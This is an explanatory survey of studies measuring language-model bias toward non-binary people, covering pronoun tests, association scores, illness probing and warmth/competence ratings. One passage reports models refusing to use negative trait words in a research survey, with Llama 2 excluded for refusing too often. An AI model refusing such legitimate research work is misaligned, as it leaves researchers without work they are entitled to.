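Many studies put non-binary people into a larger group, usually to get more data or because the groups face related kinds of discrimination. Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, collected 52 gender labels from a wiki about non-binary people and combined them with 18 ways of stating a gender and 1,520 names to make over 1.4 million prompts. On average, the most toxic continuations followed statements that someone was transgender or non-binary. As in Dev and colleagues' test of GloVe, this result is for a larger group, so it can't be attributed to non-binary people alone.

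Grouping gay, lesbian and bisexual people with non-binary people mixes gender with sexual orientation. A non-binary person can have any orientation, and most gay men are not non-binary. Of the 20 labels that Sosto and colleagues group as "queer", ten concern sexual or romantic orientation and only five name a non-binary identity: "nonbinary", "agender", "bigender", "genderfluid" and "genderqueer".

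Their results for each label show differences that the group average can hide. Labels containing "gender", such as "agender" and "genderfluid", generally drew negative words, while those containing "romantic", such as "homoromantic", drew more positive ones. "Transgender man" and "transgender woman" were mostly neutral. "Gender conforming" also drew negative words, though it describes people who fit the usual expectations, so hostility to non-binary people can't be the whole explanation.

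Pooling the labels can hide a negative score for "nonbinary". If "nonbinary" scored −0.40 and the other 19 labels averaged +0.10, the group average would be (−0.40 + 19 × 0.10) / 20 = +0.075. A researcher would report a mildly positive result for the group even though one of its labels scored strongly negative. Pooling is reasonable for a question about the whole group, but a claim about non-binary people needs a separate figure for them.

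### Languages whose grammar marks gender

In English, "clever" has the same form whoever it describes. In Spanish and many other languages, adjectives and articles change with grammatical gender. Suppose a researcher wants to compare how probable a model finds "clever" in these invented Spanish sentences:

- "El vecino es listo" (the male neighbour is clever)
- "La vecina es lista" (the female neighbour is clever)
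- "La persona no binaria es lista" (the non-binary person is clever)

The third sentence has the feminine *lista* because *persona* is a feminine noun, even when it refers to a man. So comparing the non-binary person with the man means comparing two different words, *lista* and *listo*, and any difference may come from the grammar. Some Spanish speakers use the ending *-e* for non-binary people, as in "Le vecine es liste", but these forms are rare and raise the same difficulty as English neopronouns. The unmarked comparison is also harder, because *el vecino* can mean a male neighbour or a neighbour whose gender is unspecified.

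One solution in Spanish is to use *persona* for everyone and choose trait words that have the same masculine and feminine form. "La persona no binaria es inteligente" and "La persona cisgénero es inteligente" then differ only in the identity label. "El hombre es inteligente" and "La mujer es inteligente" differ in the article and noun but use the same trait word.

Research outside English is limited. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) examines how software works out whom Dutch non-binary pronouns refer to. It also describes a Danish test in which replacing gendered pronouns with neutral ones slightly lowered performance. Neither study measures whether descriptions become more negative.

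### Checking that the model can use the pronoun

A researcher needs to know whether a model can use *xe* before interpreting its descriptions of people who use that pronoun. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, 2023) tested this by stating a person's pronouns and then leaving a gap for the model to fill, as in "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." Models averaged 34.2% accuracy for *they* and 7.7% for neopronouns.

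In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five newer models, using the versions available in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models saw no worked examples. The neopronoun column is the average of the eight sets tested.

| Model | *he* | *she* | *they* | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
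| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet handled neopronouns at least as well as *he*, but the two Qwen models did clearly worse on them. DeepSeek-V3 did badly on everything, which suggests it had trouble with the task rather than with non-binary pronouns. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 77.9% for *he* and 99.7% for *they*.

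Tang and colleagues also reversed the task. They gave models sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asked whether the person was male, female or non-binary. GPT-4o chose "non-binary" for 99.9% of sentences with neopronouns. Qwen-Turbo chose it for 87.8% overall but only 65.7% when the person had a typically male name, choosing a binary gender for the rest despite the pronoun. The reversed task didn't include *they*, although this check matters most for that pronoun.

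Models also find it easier to fill a gap with the right pronoun than to keep using that pronoun in free writing. When Shan and colleagues had models continue texts that used one of eleven pronoun sets, on average only 75% of Claude 4's pronouns and 73% of GPT-4o's belonged to the right set. This measure is strict because it counts every pronoun in the continuation, so a correct "she" for a second character can count as an error. Even so, a near-perfect score on gaps doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to the right pronoun in a long story, so researchers should run the check on the model they are testing, with the kind of text their study uses.

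### A list of terms and comparators

A sound English-language study would include the following, with the rest of the sentence kept the same:

- **No stated gender:** "the neighbour".
- **Men and women, scored separately:** "The neighbour is a man and ___" and "The neighbour is a woman and ___". These are the main comparators.
- **Cisgender men and women:** "a cisgender man" and "a cisgender woman", to show how much of a difference comes from specialised gender vocabulary.
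- **Non-binary people:** "a non-binary person", with its own figure.
- **Narrower non-binary identities:** "an agender person", "a genderfluid person" and "a genderqueer person", each reported separately and only if the model treats the label as describing a person.
- **Transgender men and women:** "a transgender man" and "a transgender woman", kept apart from the non-binary labels. Sexual orientations belong in a different comparison.
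- **Singular *they*:** "Alex uses they/them pronouns", compared with the same statement for *he* and *she*, and reported as a result about pronouns.
- **Neopronouns:** at least one set, such as *xe/xem/xyr*, stated in the same way. If the model uses the set much less accurately than *he* and *she*, its tone scores for that set should be left out of the comparison.

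## Measuring associations with word probabilities

Once a researcher has chosen the terms, the most direct test is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to them. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can't refuse, and the test also works on base models. The main difficulty is separating the effect of a word's rarity from what the model has learned about the people the word describes.

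### The association score step by step

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, designed a score for masked models that allows for a word's ordinary probability. To find out how strongly a model associates "kind" with "man", a researcher takes four steps:

1. Write a template with one place for the gender word and one for the trait: "The [gender] is [trait]."
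2. Fill in the trait and hide the gender word: "The ___ is kind." The probability of "man" in this gap is *p*.
3. Hide the trait as well: "The ___ is ___." The probability of "man" in the first gap is the *prior*.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio:

association score = log(p / prior)

A positive score means the trait makes the gender word more probable, and a negative score means it makes the word less probable.

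The invented figures below compare "man" with "enby", an informal noun for a non-binary person that comes from the initials NB.

| Word | p, with "kind" visible | Prior, with "kind" hidden | p / prior | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| enby | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.69 |

The raw probability of "man" filling the gap next to "kind" is 100 times that of the non-binary term "enby". But adding "kind" doubles the probability of "enby" and leaves that of "man" unchanged, so "enby" has the higher association score.

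Ignoring word frequency can produce a false result. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) examined an apparent link between racial animus and the associations of different groups' names in word embeddings, an older type of language program. The link disappeared once the analysis controlled for how common the names were.

Dividing by the prior doesn't remove every effect of rarity. When both probabilities are tiny, a very small change can double the ratio, as it does for "enby". Adding the trait also changes what the sentence is likely to be about. "The ___ is ___" could be about the weather or a price, while "The ___ is kind" is almost certainly about a person or an animal. The trait therefore raises the probability of any word the model treats as a word for a person, and may lower the probability of a word it doesn't treat that way.

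### Why positive traits are not enough

If "kind" raises the probability of "enby" more than that of "man", the model does not necessarily describe non-binary people more favourably, because "cruel" might raise the probability of "enby" even more. Kurita and colleagues found a similar pattern for men and women when they tested BERT with 234 positive and 292 negative adjectives. They found that 80.0% of the positive adjectives and 78.9% of the negative ones had a stronger association with "he" than with "she", so testing only the positive ones would have suggested a bias in favour of men.

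To measure valence, a researcher needs both kinds of trait and both genders. The figures below are invented averages over many traits.

| Gender word | Positive traits | Negative traits | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary term | 0.70 | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| "man" | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

On positive traits alone, the non-binary term is ahead by 0.60. The contrast that can establish negativity is

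(positive − negative for non-binary) − (positive − negative for men)

which here is −0.40 − 0.10 = −0.50. This is a valence difference, and its sign shows that the model's associations are less favourable to non-binary people. The researcher then repeats the calculation with "woman".

Subtracting within each gender removes anything that raises or lowers a gender word's probability equally next to all traits, such as whether the model treats it as a word for a person. Subtracting between genders then removes any difference between negative and positive words that is the same whoever the sentence describes. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) works through the same calculation with "orchid" and "termite" as the groups and "pleasurable" and "filthy" as the traits.

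*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) shows why these measures need a comparison group. It tested StereoSet, a benchmark that compares the probabilities of a stereotypical word and its opposite in the same sentence, such as "lazy" and "diligent" in a sentence about women. The masked model RoBERTa gave the stereotypical word the higher probability in 71% of the gender sentences. When the researchers swapped the gender, it still did so in 64%, partly because the stereotypical words tended to be more common.

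Pikuliak and colleagues proposed a score with both subtractions. They still found a stereotype on average, but its direction matched the original measure's in only 56% of the sentences. Incidental wording can still affect the score. In their Slovak sentences about what men and women know how to do, changing the present tense to the past often reversed the result. They compared only men and women.

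### Seven masked models and nine groups of traits

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) is the largest application of the association score to neopronouns. It covers seven masked models: the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the smaller DistilBERT. All seven were trained on text collected no later than 2019.

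The main test used 82 trait words, all of which the researchers classed as positive. The words covered four dimensions of character (empathy, order, resourcefulness and serenity) and the five standard personality dimensions in psychology (extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). The researchers put them into six sentence templates, ranging from "my mother is cautious" to "people admire him because of his cautious personality". They also hid words such as "his" that would have revealed the gender. To represent men and women, they used 94 pairs of words, including "father" and "mother", and "wizard" and "witch". A further analysis added five neopronouns: *co*, *vi*, *xe*, *cy* and *ze*.

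A plain average would ignore the fact that some templates and traits produce high scores whoever the sentence describes. Shrestha and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that splits each score into parts:

score = baseline + gender effect + template effect + trait effect + error

The gender effect is the average difference in scores between two genders. The regression treats the templates and trait words as samples from larger sets and estimates how much scores vary among them. This makes the estimated gender effect depend less on a few unusual sentences.

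The regression also gives more weight to sentences that are more predictable to the language model. Each sentence's weight is 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity, which is higher when the words are less predictable. BERT-large, for example, gave "She is a considerate person" a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" one of 13.8, so the first sentence counts nearly eight times as much.

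Finally, the researchers calculated an effect size, R², which is the share of the variation in scores that gender explains. They counted a difference as bias only if it was statistically significant and gender explained at least 1% of the variation. They called an effect of 1% to 9% small and one of 9% to 25% medium.

The table gives the results for "order", which includes traits such as "careful", "disciplined" and "tidy". Negative numbers mean that the traits had a weaker association with neopronouns.

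| Model | Neopronouns minus men | Neopronouns minus women |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 (small) | −0.79 (no bias) |
| RoBERTa-base | −1.00 (small) | −0.94 (small) |
| DistilBERT | −0.71 (small) | −0.74 (small) |
| BERT-large | −0.80 (small) | −0.15 (no bias) |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.38 (no bias) | −0.61 (no bias) |
| ALBERT-base | −8.18 (medium) | −8.31 (medium) |
| ALBERT-large | −4.12 (small) | −4.34 (small) |

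Results on the other eight dimensions look similar. Most models showed small or no bias against neopronouns, while the two ALBERT models showed large gaps throughout. But ALBERT was the only model family with no bias between men and women on any dimension, so it would have looked the fairest in a study that compared only men and women.

If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 8.18 means that the traits raised the probability of men's words about 3,600 times as much as that of neopronouns. *Co* is also an abbreviation of "company", and *vi* is a Roman numeral. The gap is more likely to have arisen because ALBERT didn't treat them as words for people, which made them very improbable once a trait called for a person, than because it associated people who use neopronouns with untidiness. If so, negative traits would produce a similar gap. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the training text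 contained too little about non-binary people and call for controlled experiments.

The effect sizes also need careful interpretation because the neopronoun group is much smaller than the group it is compared with. The share of variation that a gap of a given size explains is roughly proportional to q(1 − q), where *q* is one group's share of the data. This is 0.25 for two equal groups, but about 0.05 for five neopronouns and 94 other words. That may be why a gap of 4.12 in ALBERT-large counts as small, while a gap of 1.08 between men and women in RoBERTa-large counts as medium. Some of the gap may also be grammatical, because the comparison is between pronouns and a list made up almost entirely of nouns.

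### What changed when the test included negative traits

The main results don't show whether any of the seven models describes non-binary people negatively, because they cover only positive traits. Shrestha and colleagues added negative traits in one follow-up test, for men and women in RoBERTa-large. With positive traits alone, the model associated the traits more strongly with women's words than with men's on seven of the nine dimensions. They then added an opposite for each trait, such as "careless" for "careful", and reversed the sign of its score. The bias disappeared on every dimension except resourcefulness. For serenity the gap fell from 1.00 to 0.08, which implies that the model associated women's words more strongly with the negative traits as well.

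Repeating this with neopronouns would have been useful. The trait lists would need some editing first, because some words aren't clearly positive or negative. "Conservative" counts as positive under order and negative under empathy, while "liberal" does the reverse. "Assertive" is positive under extroversion and negative under serenity.

The choice of template mattered too. In BERT-large, templates that contained the word "personality" showed no bias between men and women, while the other two templates showed a bias in favour of men on all nine dimensions. For empathy, the gap was 0.07 with the "personality" templates and 2.49 with the others. The regression can average over such differences, but it can't determine which template is right.

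### A weaker association or a rarer word?

Shrestha and colleagues also ran a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model from 2024. Since it doesn't fill gaps, they measured how predictable it found each whole sentence. Their measure was sentence loss, which is normally the average of the negative log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

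A lower loss means a more predictable sentence, which they interpreted as a stronger association between the gender and the trait.

For "order", the loss was 1.56 higher with neopronouns than with men's words and 1.60 higher than with women's. The paper reports these gaps as −1.56 and −1.60 because it subtracts the neopronoun loss from the others. On the other dimensions, the gaps ranged from 1.39 to 1.71, with medium to large effect sizes. The losses for men's and women's words never differed by more than 0.09.

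These gaps could come from the pronoun alone, because sentence loss includes the loss on the pronoun and doesn't correct for the pronoun's prior probability. Suppose "He is a careful person." and "Xe is a careful person." have six tokens each, including the full stop, and differ only in how probable the pronoun is. In Dev and colleagues' Wikipedia count, "he" was roughly 3,300 times as common as "xe", and the natural logarithm of 3,300 is about 8.1. The average loss would then differ by 8.1 / 6 = 1.35, which is close to the gaps in the study, even though the trait has played no part. This is only a rough estimate, because Llama learned from far more than Wikipedia and most of the men's words in the test are rarer than "he".

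Splitting neopronouns into several tokens can add to the gap. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models give a string of characters significantly more probability when it is a single token than when it is split. The gaps are also nearly equal across nine different dimensions, which is consistent with the pronoun itself lowering the probability, because an attitude towards the people it refers to would more plausibly vary from trait to trait.

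A similar measure gave an absurd result for race in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). Under a small GPT-2 model, sentences with the word "black" had, on average, about ten times the perplexity of sentences with an archaic slur for Black people, although the slur is clearly less respectful. The paper recommends reporting word frequencies alongside such scores.

Unfamiliarity therefore explains the Llama result better than attitude does, and Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the model's poor handling of neopronouns may be the cause. An unfavourable attitude could still exist, but this test can't detect it.

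A better test would exclude the pronoun's probability. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) breaks down the difference between two sentences' scores by token to check whether the difference comes from the words that are supposed to matter. To apply this to pronouns, a researcher would compare the probability of "careful" after "Xe is a" and after "He is a", do the same for "careless", and calculate the positive-minus-negative contrast from the four probabilities.

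Even then, a contrast near zero could mean either that the model has no stereotype or that it has barely learned the pronoun. To address this, *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in Goa, also scores whether the model can distinguish meaningful sentences from anomalous ones. A similar check for neopronouns could test whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Xe is a careful person" than to "Xe is a Tuesday person".

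### Gender labels and illness

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, put the gender in the prompt and measured the probability of what came next. The model doesn't have to predict the gender label, so the label's rarity doesn't directly lower the score. They tested 16 openly available models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families. The models had between 60 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Even the newest had training data that ended around 2023.

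The prompt was "The person who is [gender] has", followed by one of 110 illnesses, of which 40 were mental and 70 physical. The gender terms included "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid", "transgender" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous people in North America use. For each illness, the score compared the term with "a man":

log P(illness | gender term) − log P(illness | "a man")

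If a model gave "depression" a probability of 0.004 after "The person who is nonbinary has" and 0.001 after "The person who is a man has", the score would be log 4, or about 1.39.

This is closely related to the association score. By Bayes' rule, the amount by which a gender raises the probability of a trait equals the amount by which the trait raises the probability of the gender:

P(trait | gender) / P(trait) = P(gender | trait) / P(gender)

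If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, Hafner and colleagues' score would therefore equal the difference between two association scores. Real models' probabilities aren't, but the two methods measure the same kind of thing.

Compared with "a man", the transgender and gender-diverse terms consistently shifted predictions towards mental rather than physical illnesses. The shift appeared in every model for "nonbinary". For "a woman", it appeared in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral (the larger of the two Mistral models). No single illness accounted for the pattern, although body dysmorphia was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times. Post-traumatic stress, panic disorder and anorexia also ranked high for some terms.

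Some individual results were clearly spurious. GPT-2 gave "coronavirus" a lower probability after the gender-diverse terms than after "a man", although its training data ended in 2017, before the pandemic. With 110 illnesses and 16 models, some large differences will also arise by chance (see the later section on statistics). The overall shift towards mental illness is better evidence than any single result.

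Comparing mental with physical illness has the same advantage as comparing negative with positive traits, because it removes any general tendency of a label to make illness words more or less probable. But both kinds of illness are negative, so the result doesn't show that the models describe non-binary people more negatively overall. Testing that would require neutral or favourable endings as well, such as "has good friends". The study shows a specific stereotype associating non-binary people with mental illness, which has a history in psychiatry. Hafner and colleagues point out that the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed "gender identity disorder" until 2013, when "gender dysphoria" replaced it.

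Texts that discuss this history, including those that criticise it, place gender-diverse identities near the vocabulary of mental illness. A model could learn the association from these texts even if none of them calls non-binary people ill. *Guilt by Association* (2026) examines a similar effect for men and women, using sentences that contain no information about the person's gender, such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". It attributes this gender bias to "semantic leakage", in which one concept influences predictions about another just because it appears nearby.

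Real differences in illness rates could also contribute. *Hurtful Words* (2020), which used association scores on medical text, warns that many conditions aren't equally common in men and women, so a significant score doesn't necessarily reflect unintended bias. Hafner and colleagues did not compare their results with medical data.

An association with some basis in fact can still cause harm. Hafner and colleagues warn of diagnostic overshadowing, in which a doctor attributes a patient's physical symptoms to mental illness. A model that attributed a non-binary patient's chest pain to mental illness in this way would cause allocational harm. The study measured word probabilities, not diagnoses, so it gives a reason to test medical systems for this error but doesn't show that they make it.

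### Non-human words and larger models

Hafner and colleagues used a second set of prompts to see which gender terms the models would produce. Each prompt began with a sex characteristic, as in "The person who has testosterone is", and ended with a gender term. In all ten contexts, every model gave its highest probability to "a man" or "a woman".

As a baseline, Hafner and colleagues also measured the probabilities of 47 random nouns that don't refer to people, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In T5-3B, the largest T5 model, every gender term except "a man" and "a woman" was less probable than the median noun. In Mixtral, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The researchers conclude that some models may not have learned that these terms refer to people.

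The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The nouns were similar in length to the gender terms, but the researchers didn't match them for frequency, and some, such as "apartment" and "marketing", are very common. A word can fall below this baseline just because it is rare, and the prior in an association score is meant to correct for that. The same terms also changed the models' illness predictions when they appeared in the prompt, so they weren't meaningless as input. The baseline shows that the models would seldom produce these words, which is itself a form of erasure, but it doesn't show that the models have learned nothing about them.

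Larger models linked gender more closely to sex characteristics. The study measured this link by comparing expected pairings, such as "testosterone" with "a man", to all other pairings. The measure rose from 0.42 in the smallest T5 model to 3.22 in Mixtral, and its rank correlation with model size was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the link always grew with size. The measure uses raw probabilities, so some of the increase could come from larger models predicting more accurately how rare the other gender terms are. It also comes only from the prompts about sex characteristics, so it does not show whether the link between gender diversity and mental illness grows with size. In Shrestha and colleagues' test, the gap for neopronouns was smaller in ALBERT-large than in ALBERT-base, so larger models do not always do worse.

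### Do other tests agree with word probabilities?

A word-probability test would be more useful if it predicted how a model behaves in other tasks. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) checked whether it does by testing the same stereotypes in two ways in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. The stereotypes came from a survey of LGBTQ+ people, so they were explicitly negative, as in "Riley is just confused".

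The first test compared the probability of each stereotype in a sentence about an LGBTQ+ person with its probability in a sentence about a straight or cisgender person. The score was the percentage of comparisons in which the stereotype was more probable for the LGBTQ+ person, so an unbiased model would score 50%. The nine models, all versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, scored between 56% and 74%. The second test used models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how strongly they predicted that "Riley is just confused" follows from "Riley is nonbinary" and from "Riley is cisgender".

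The word-probability and inference tests barely agreed. Across six of the models, each in its original form and after two kinds of retraining to reduce bias, scores on one test explained at most 33% of the variation in scores on the other. After further training on news about the community, one version of BERT improved on word probabilities, from 71% to 59%, but got worse on inference, from 63% to 80%. Different ways of scoring the inference test also often gave conflicting results, so the weak agreement between the two tests doesn't prove that word probabilities are the wrong measure.

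The word-probability scores were also sensitive to the comparison term. "Cis" appeared unusually often among the most extreme results, probably because it was rare in the models' training data. A rare word can therefore distort the comparison even when it describes the majority. The scores pool nine LGBTQ+ groups, so they don't give a separate result for non-binary people.

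## Asking models to rate genders and pair them with words

Companies often don't release the word probabilities of their chat models, and a test of probabilities doesn't show how a model answers a question. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking the model questions and scoring its answers. They might ask it to rate how competent non-binary people are from 1 to 5, or to assign each word in a list, such as "joyful" or "awful", to a group. Psychologists developed both tasks for people, so researchers can compare a model's answers with human ones.

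### Warmth and competence

Rating studies often use the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It describes the stereotype of a group with two ratings, warmth and competence. Warmth concerns the group's intentions, with words such as "friendly" and "sincere". Competence concerns its ability to act on them, with words such as "capable" and "intelligent".

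A group can be rated high on warmth and low on competence, or the reverse, because the two ratings have different sources. *The Effects of Occupational Status and Sex-Typed Jobs* explains that people tend to see a group as competent if it has high status, and as warm if it doesn't compete with others. *Disabled or Cyborg?* gives older people and people with physical disabilities as examples of groups seen as warm but incompetent, which attracts pity. Homeless people and drug addicts get low ratings on both, which goes with contempt. Klysing, Lindqvist and Björklund (2021), in *Stereotype Content at the Intersection of Gender and Sexual Orientation*, describe a similar trade-off in traditional gender stereotypes, which present women as warm but less competent and men as competent but less warm.

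The theory therefore implies measuring the valence difference separately for warmth and competence. If non-binary people score half a point above men for warmth and half a point below them for competence, the average difference is zero, even though the stereotype is not neutral.

### A survey of 97 people and three models

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, surveyed 97 people fluent in English and put similar questions to three chat models: GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest chat version of Llama 2. They ran the tests in August 2024, so all three models are now old. The survey covered women, men, non-binary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Each group has its own scores, although the groups overlap. Only about 2% of the participants were non-binary themselves.

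Each participant completed three tasks for each group. In the rating task, they judged how well a trait word described the group in the eyes of society, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). In the selection task, they picked the word from a list that best described the group. In the elicitation task, they supplied words of their own. The models did the same tasks many times, with eleven words for warmth and eleven for competence. The participants used a shorter list to make the survey less tiring.

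Human participants rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. They rated non-binary people lowest for competence and below most other groups for warmth. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed women, men, heterosexual people and non-binary people in the same relative positions as the participants did. Gemini differed and tended to give low competence ratings to the groups it rated as warm. Ostrow and Lopez report that the models' rankings correlated strongly with the human ranking for competence and moderately for warmth.

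A rank correlation shows only whether two lists have the same order. The average human ratings ranged from about 2 to 4, while the models' ratings all fell between 3 and 4, so the models were more positive overall. Suppose human raters give non-binary people 2.4 for competence and men 3.6, and a model gives them 3.3 and 3.7. The order is the same, but the valence difference is −1.2 for the human raters and −0.4 for the model.

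Human participants gave their harshest judgments of non-binary people in the selection task, where they could choose from ten positive words and their opposites, such as "cold" for "warm". They judged non-binary people more negatively than any other group. Ostrow and Lopez gave the models only the positive words, after finding that they generally refused to use the negative ones, so the models couldn't have produced the same result. Their choices instead show which kind of positive word they preferred for a group. Gemini, for instance, chose almost entirely warmth words for some groups and competence words for others. The results exclude Llama 2 because it refused too often.

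The lack of negative words also limits the rating task, but less severely, because a model can still rate a gender negatively by giving "capable" a low score. As with association scores, high scores for positive words alone don't establish that the model rates that gender favourably overall.

In the elicitation task, people and models could choose any words. The table lists the most frequent ones for three of the seven groups.

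| Source | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | strong, leader, confident, aggressive, leaders | emotional, caring, weak, nurturing, insecure | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak |
| GPT-3.5 | competent, assertive, traditional, conservative, confident | compassionate, empathetic, nurturing, emotional, multitasking | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive |
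| Gemini 1.5 | strong, rational, independent, competitive, provider | nurturing, empathetic, emotional, communicative, intuitive | fluid, creative, brave, open-minded, diverse |
| Llama 2 | intelligent, confident, friendly, ambitious, hardworking | vulnerable, brave, creative, nurturing, emotional | gender fluidity, androgyny, expressiveness, vibrant, creativity |

Four of the human participants' five words for non-binary people are unfavourable, but none of the models' fifteen is. Ostrow and Lopez conclude that both people and models hold more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. The ratings support that conclusion for non-binary people, but these word lists don't. The lists do suggest a stereotype of non-binary people as brave, creative and open-minded. Several of the words, such as "fluid" and "androgyny", mostly restate the label.

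Ostrow and Lopez scored such words using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for the purpose, which covered 45% of the distinct words. For the rest, they used an OpenAI program to measure each word's cosine similarity to the average of the trait words for warmth or competence, and counted the word towards that trait if the similarity was above 0.55. "Brave" and "courageous" count towards competence, so a model that keeps praising non-binary people for their courage raises their competence score.

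Similarity also gives little indication of whether a word belongs at the high or low end of a dimension. Dörr, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *gender.neutral@work.de*, applied a related method to people's descriptions of job applicants and cautioned that it can't distinguish the two ends. "Healthy" and "unhealthy" are both close to the topic of health, and "incapable" might likewise count towards competence.

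### How the stories differed

Few people ask a chat model to rate social groups, but many use one for creative writing, so Ostrow and Lopez also gave the models five writing prompts, such as a request for a story about a non-binary character. They collected 50 texts about each group, kept only the nouns, adjectives and verbs, and classified these words as before.

The counts matched the human survey less closely than the models' survey answers had. Warmth words outnumbered competence words for most groups, although the groups' relative positions on competence still resembled the human ones. Much of the vocabulary was generic, with plenty of eyes, hair, villages and towns whoever the story was about. To find the words that set a group apart, Ostrow and Lopez calculated a ratio for each word:

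ratio = P(word | group) / P(word)

If "misunderstood" made up 0.2% of the words in stories about non-binary people and 0.05% in all stories, its ratio would be 4. Chance can easily inflate such ratios in a small sample. This may be why GPT-3.5's distinctive words for non-binary characters include "beacon" and Llama 2's include "slender".

Other words fit a clearer pattern. The models had used flattering adjectives for non-binary people in the survey, but in the stories they wrote about the hardships non-binary people face. Gemini's distinctive words for non-binary characters included "expectations", and Llama 2's included "challenges". One non-binary character "often felt misunderstood", and "whispers and sideways glances" followed them, while a man in another story learned to climb rocks and became "stronger and more confident".

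A story in which neighbours are hostile to a character doesn't describe that character negatively. It may well make the reader sympathise with them, and a count of warmth and competence words misses the hostility. But if models usually write about hardship for non-binary characters and self-improvement for men, that is still a stereotype. Ostrow and Lopez make a plausible case that this happens, using quotations and lists of distinctive words, but they don't count how many of the stories centre on hardship.

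### What society thinks and what the model predicts

The survey prompts asked the models how society sees each group, and some added that the researcher was not interested in the model's personal beliefs. Ostrow and Lopez used this wording because psychologists use it with people, who may be reluctant to admit a prejudice but willing to report that others have it. A low rating for non-binary people can therefore be an accurate report of other people's prejudice. A model that answered "5, extremely competent" might look less biased while describing society's views less accurately.

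The rating task is good evidence that a model has learned a stereotype, which may influence its answers to prompts that don't mention society's opinion, such as requests for stories. But the ratings alone can't show that the model describes non-binary people negatively when it isn't reporting what others think.

Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Samaritan*, asked models to predict behaviour instead. They wrote 103 everyday scenarios in which someone could help another person, and worded each in four ways. Ten models, current in November 2024, then estimated how likely the potential helper was to act, from 1 to 100. The potential helper was "a person" in the control version and a man, a woman or a non-binary person in the others.

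On average, the models rated men 0.50 points lower than the unmarked "person", women 1.77 points higher and non-binary people 6.69 points higher. Non-binary people therefore scored about 7.2 points higher in valence than men and 4.9 points higher than women. Nine of the ten models rated non-binary people higher than the unmarked "person" by a statistically significant margin. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gap, at 11.84 points. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, which rated non-binary people 1.23 points lower.

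Willingness to help is close to warmth, so this looks like the opposite of Ostrow and Lopez's result. The two results can be compatible, because a model may rate non-binary people as less warm when asked how society sees them and still predict that a particular non-binary person will stop to help a stranger. The studies also used different models, scales and traits, so only a test that put both questions to the same model could show whether the wording explains the difference.

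The high scores for non-binary people may have other explanations. Men scored almost the same as a person whose gender wasn't stated, so Fagan and colleagues suggest that the models treat a man as the default. This also means that stating a gender doesn't raise the score by itself. An unusual label might raise it, but the study didn't test this by including "cisgender man" or "cisgender woman". It also averaged the scores for "gender queer individual", "non-binary individual" and "enby" into one figure. Fagan and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with how often people of each gender help, so the scores show that the models rated non-binary people more favourably, but not whether that difference is wrong.

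### How people rate non-binary people

Comparing a model with a human baseline shows whether it repeats, softens or exaggerates people's stereotypes. Ostrow and Lopez's survey provides such a baseline, but psychologists have found mixed results.

McCarty and Burt (2024), in *Understanding Perceptions of Gender Non-Binary People*, ran three studies with about 1,300 participants. The first asked how American society sees non-binary people, and the other two asked for the participants' own views. In all three, participants rated non-binary people as less competent than men and women. They also considered non-binary identities less valid. The results for warmth were inconsistent. The direction of the competence result was therefore the same whether people were asked for society's view or their own, but it could differ between the two questions for a chat model trained to avoid insulting generalisations.

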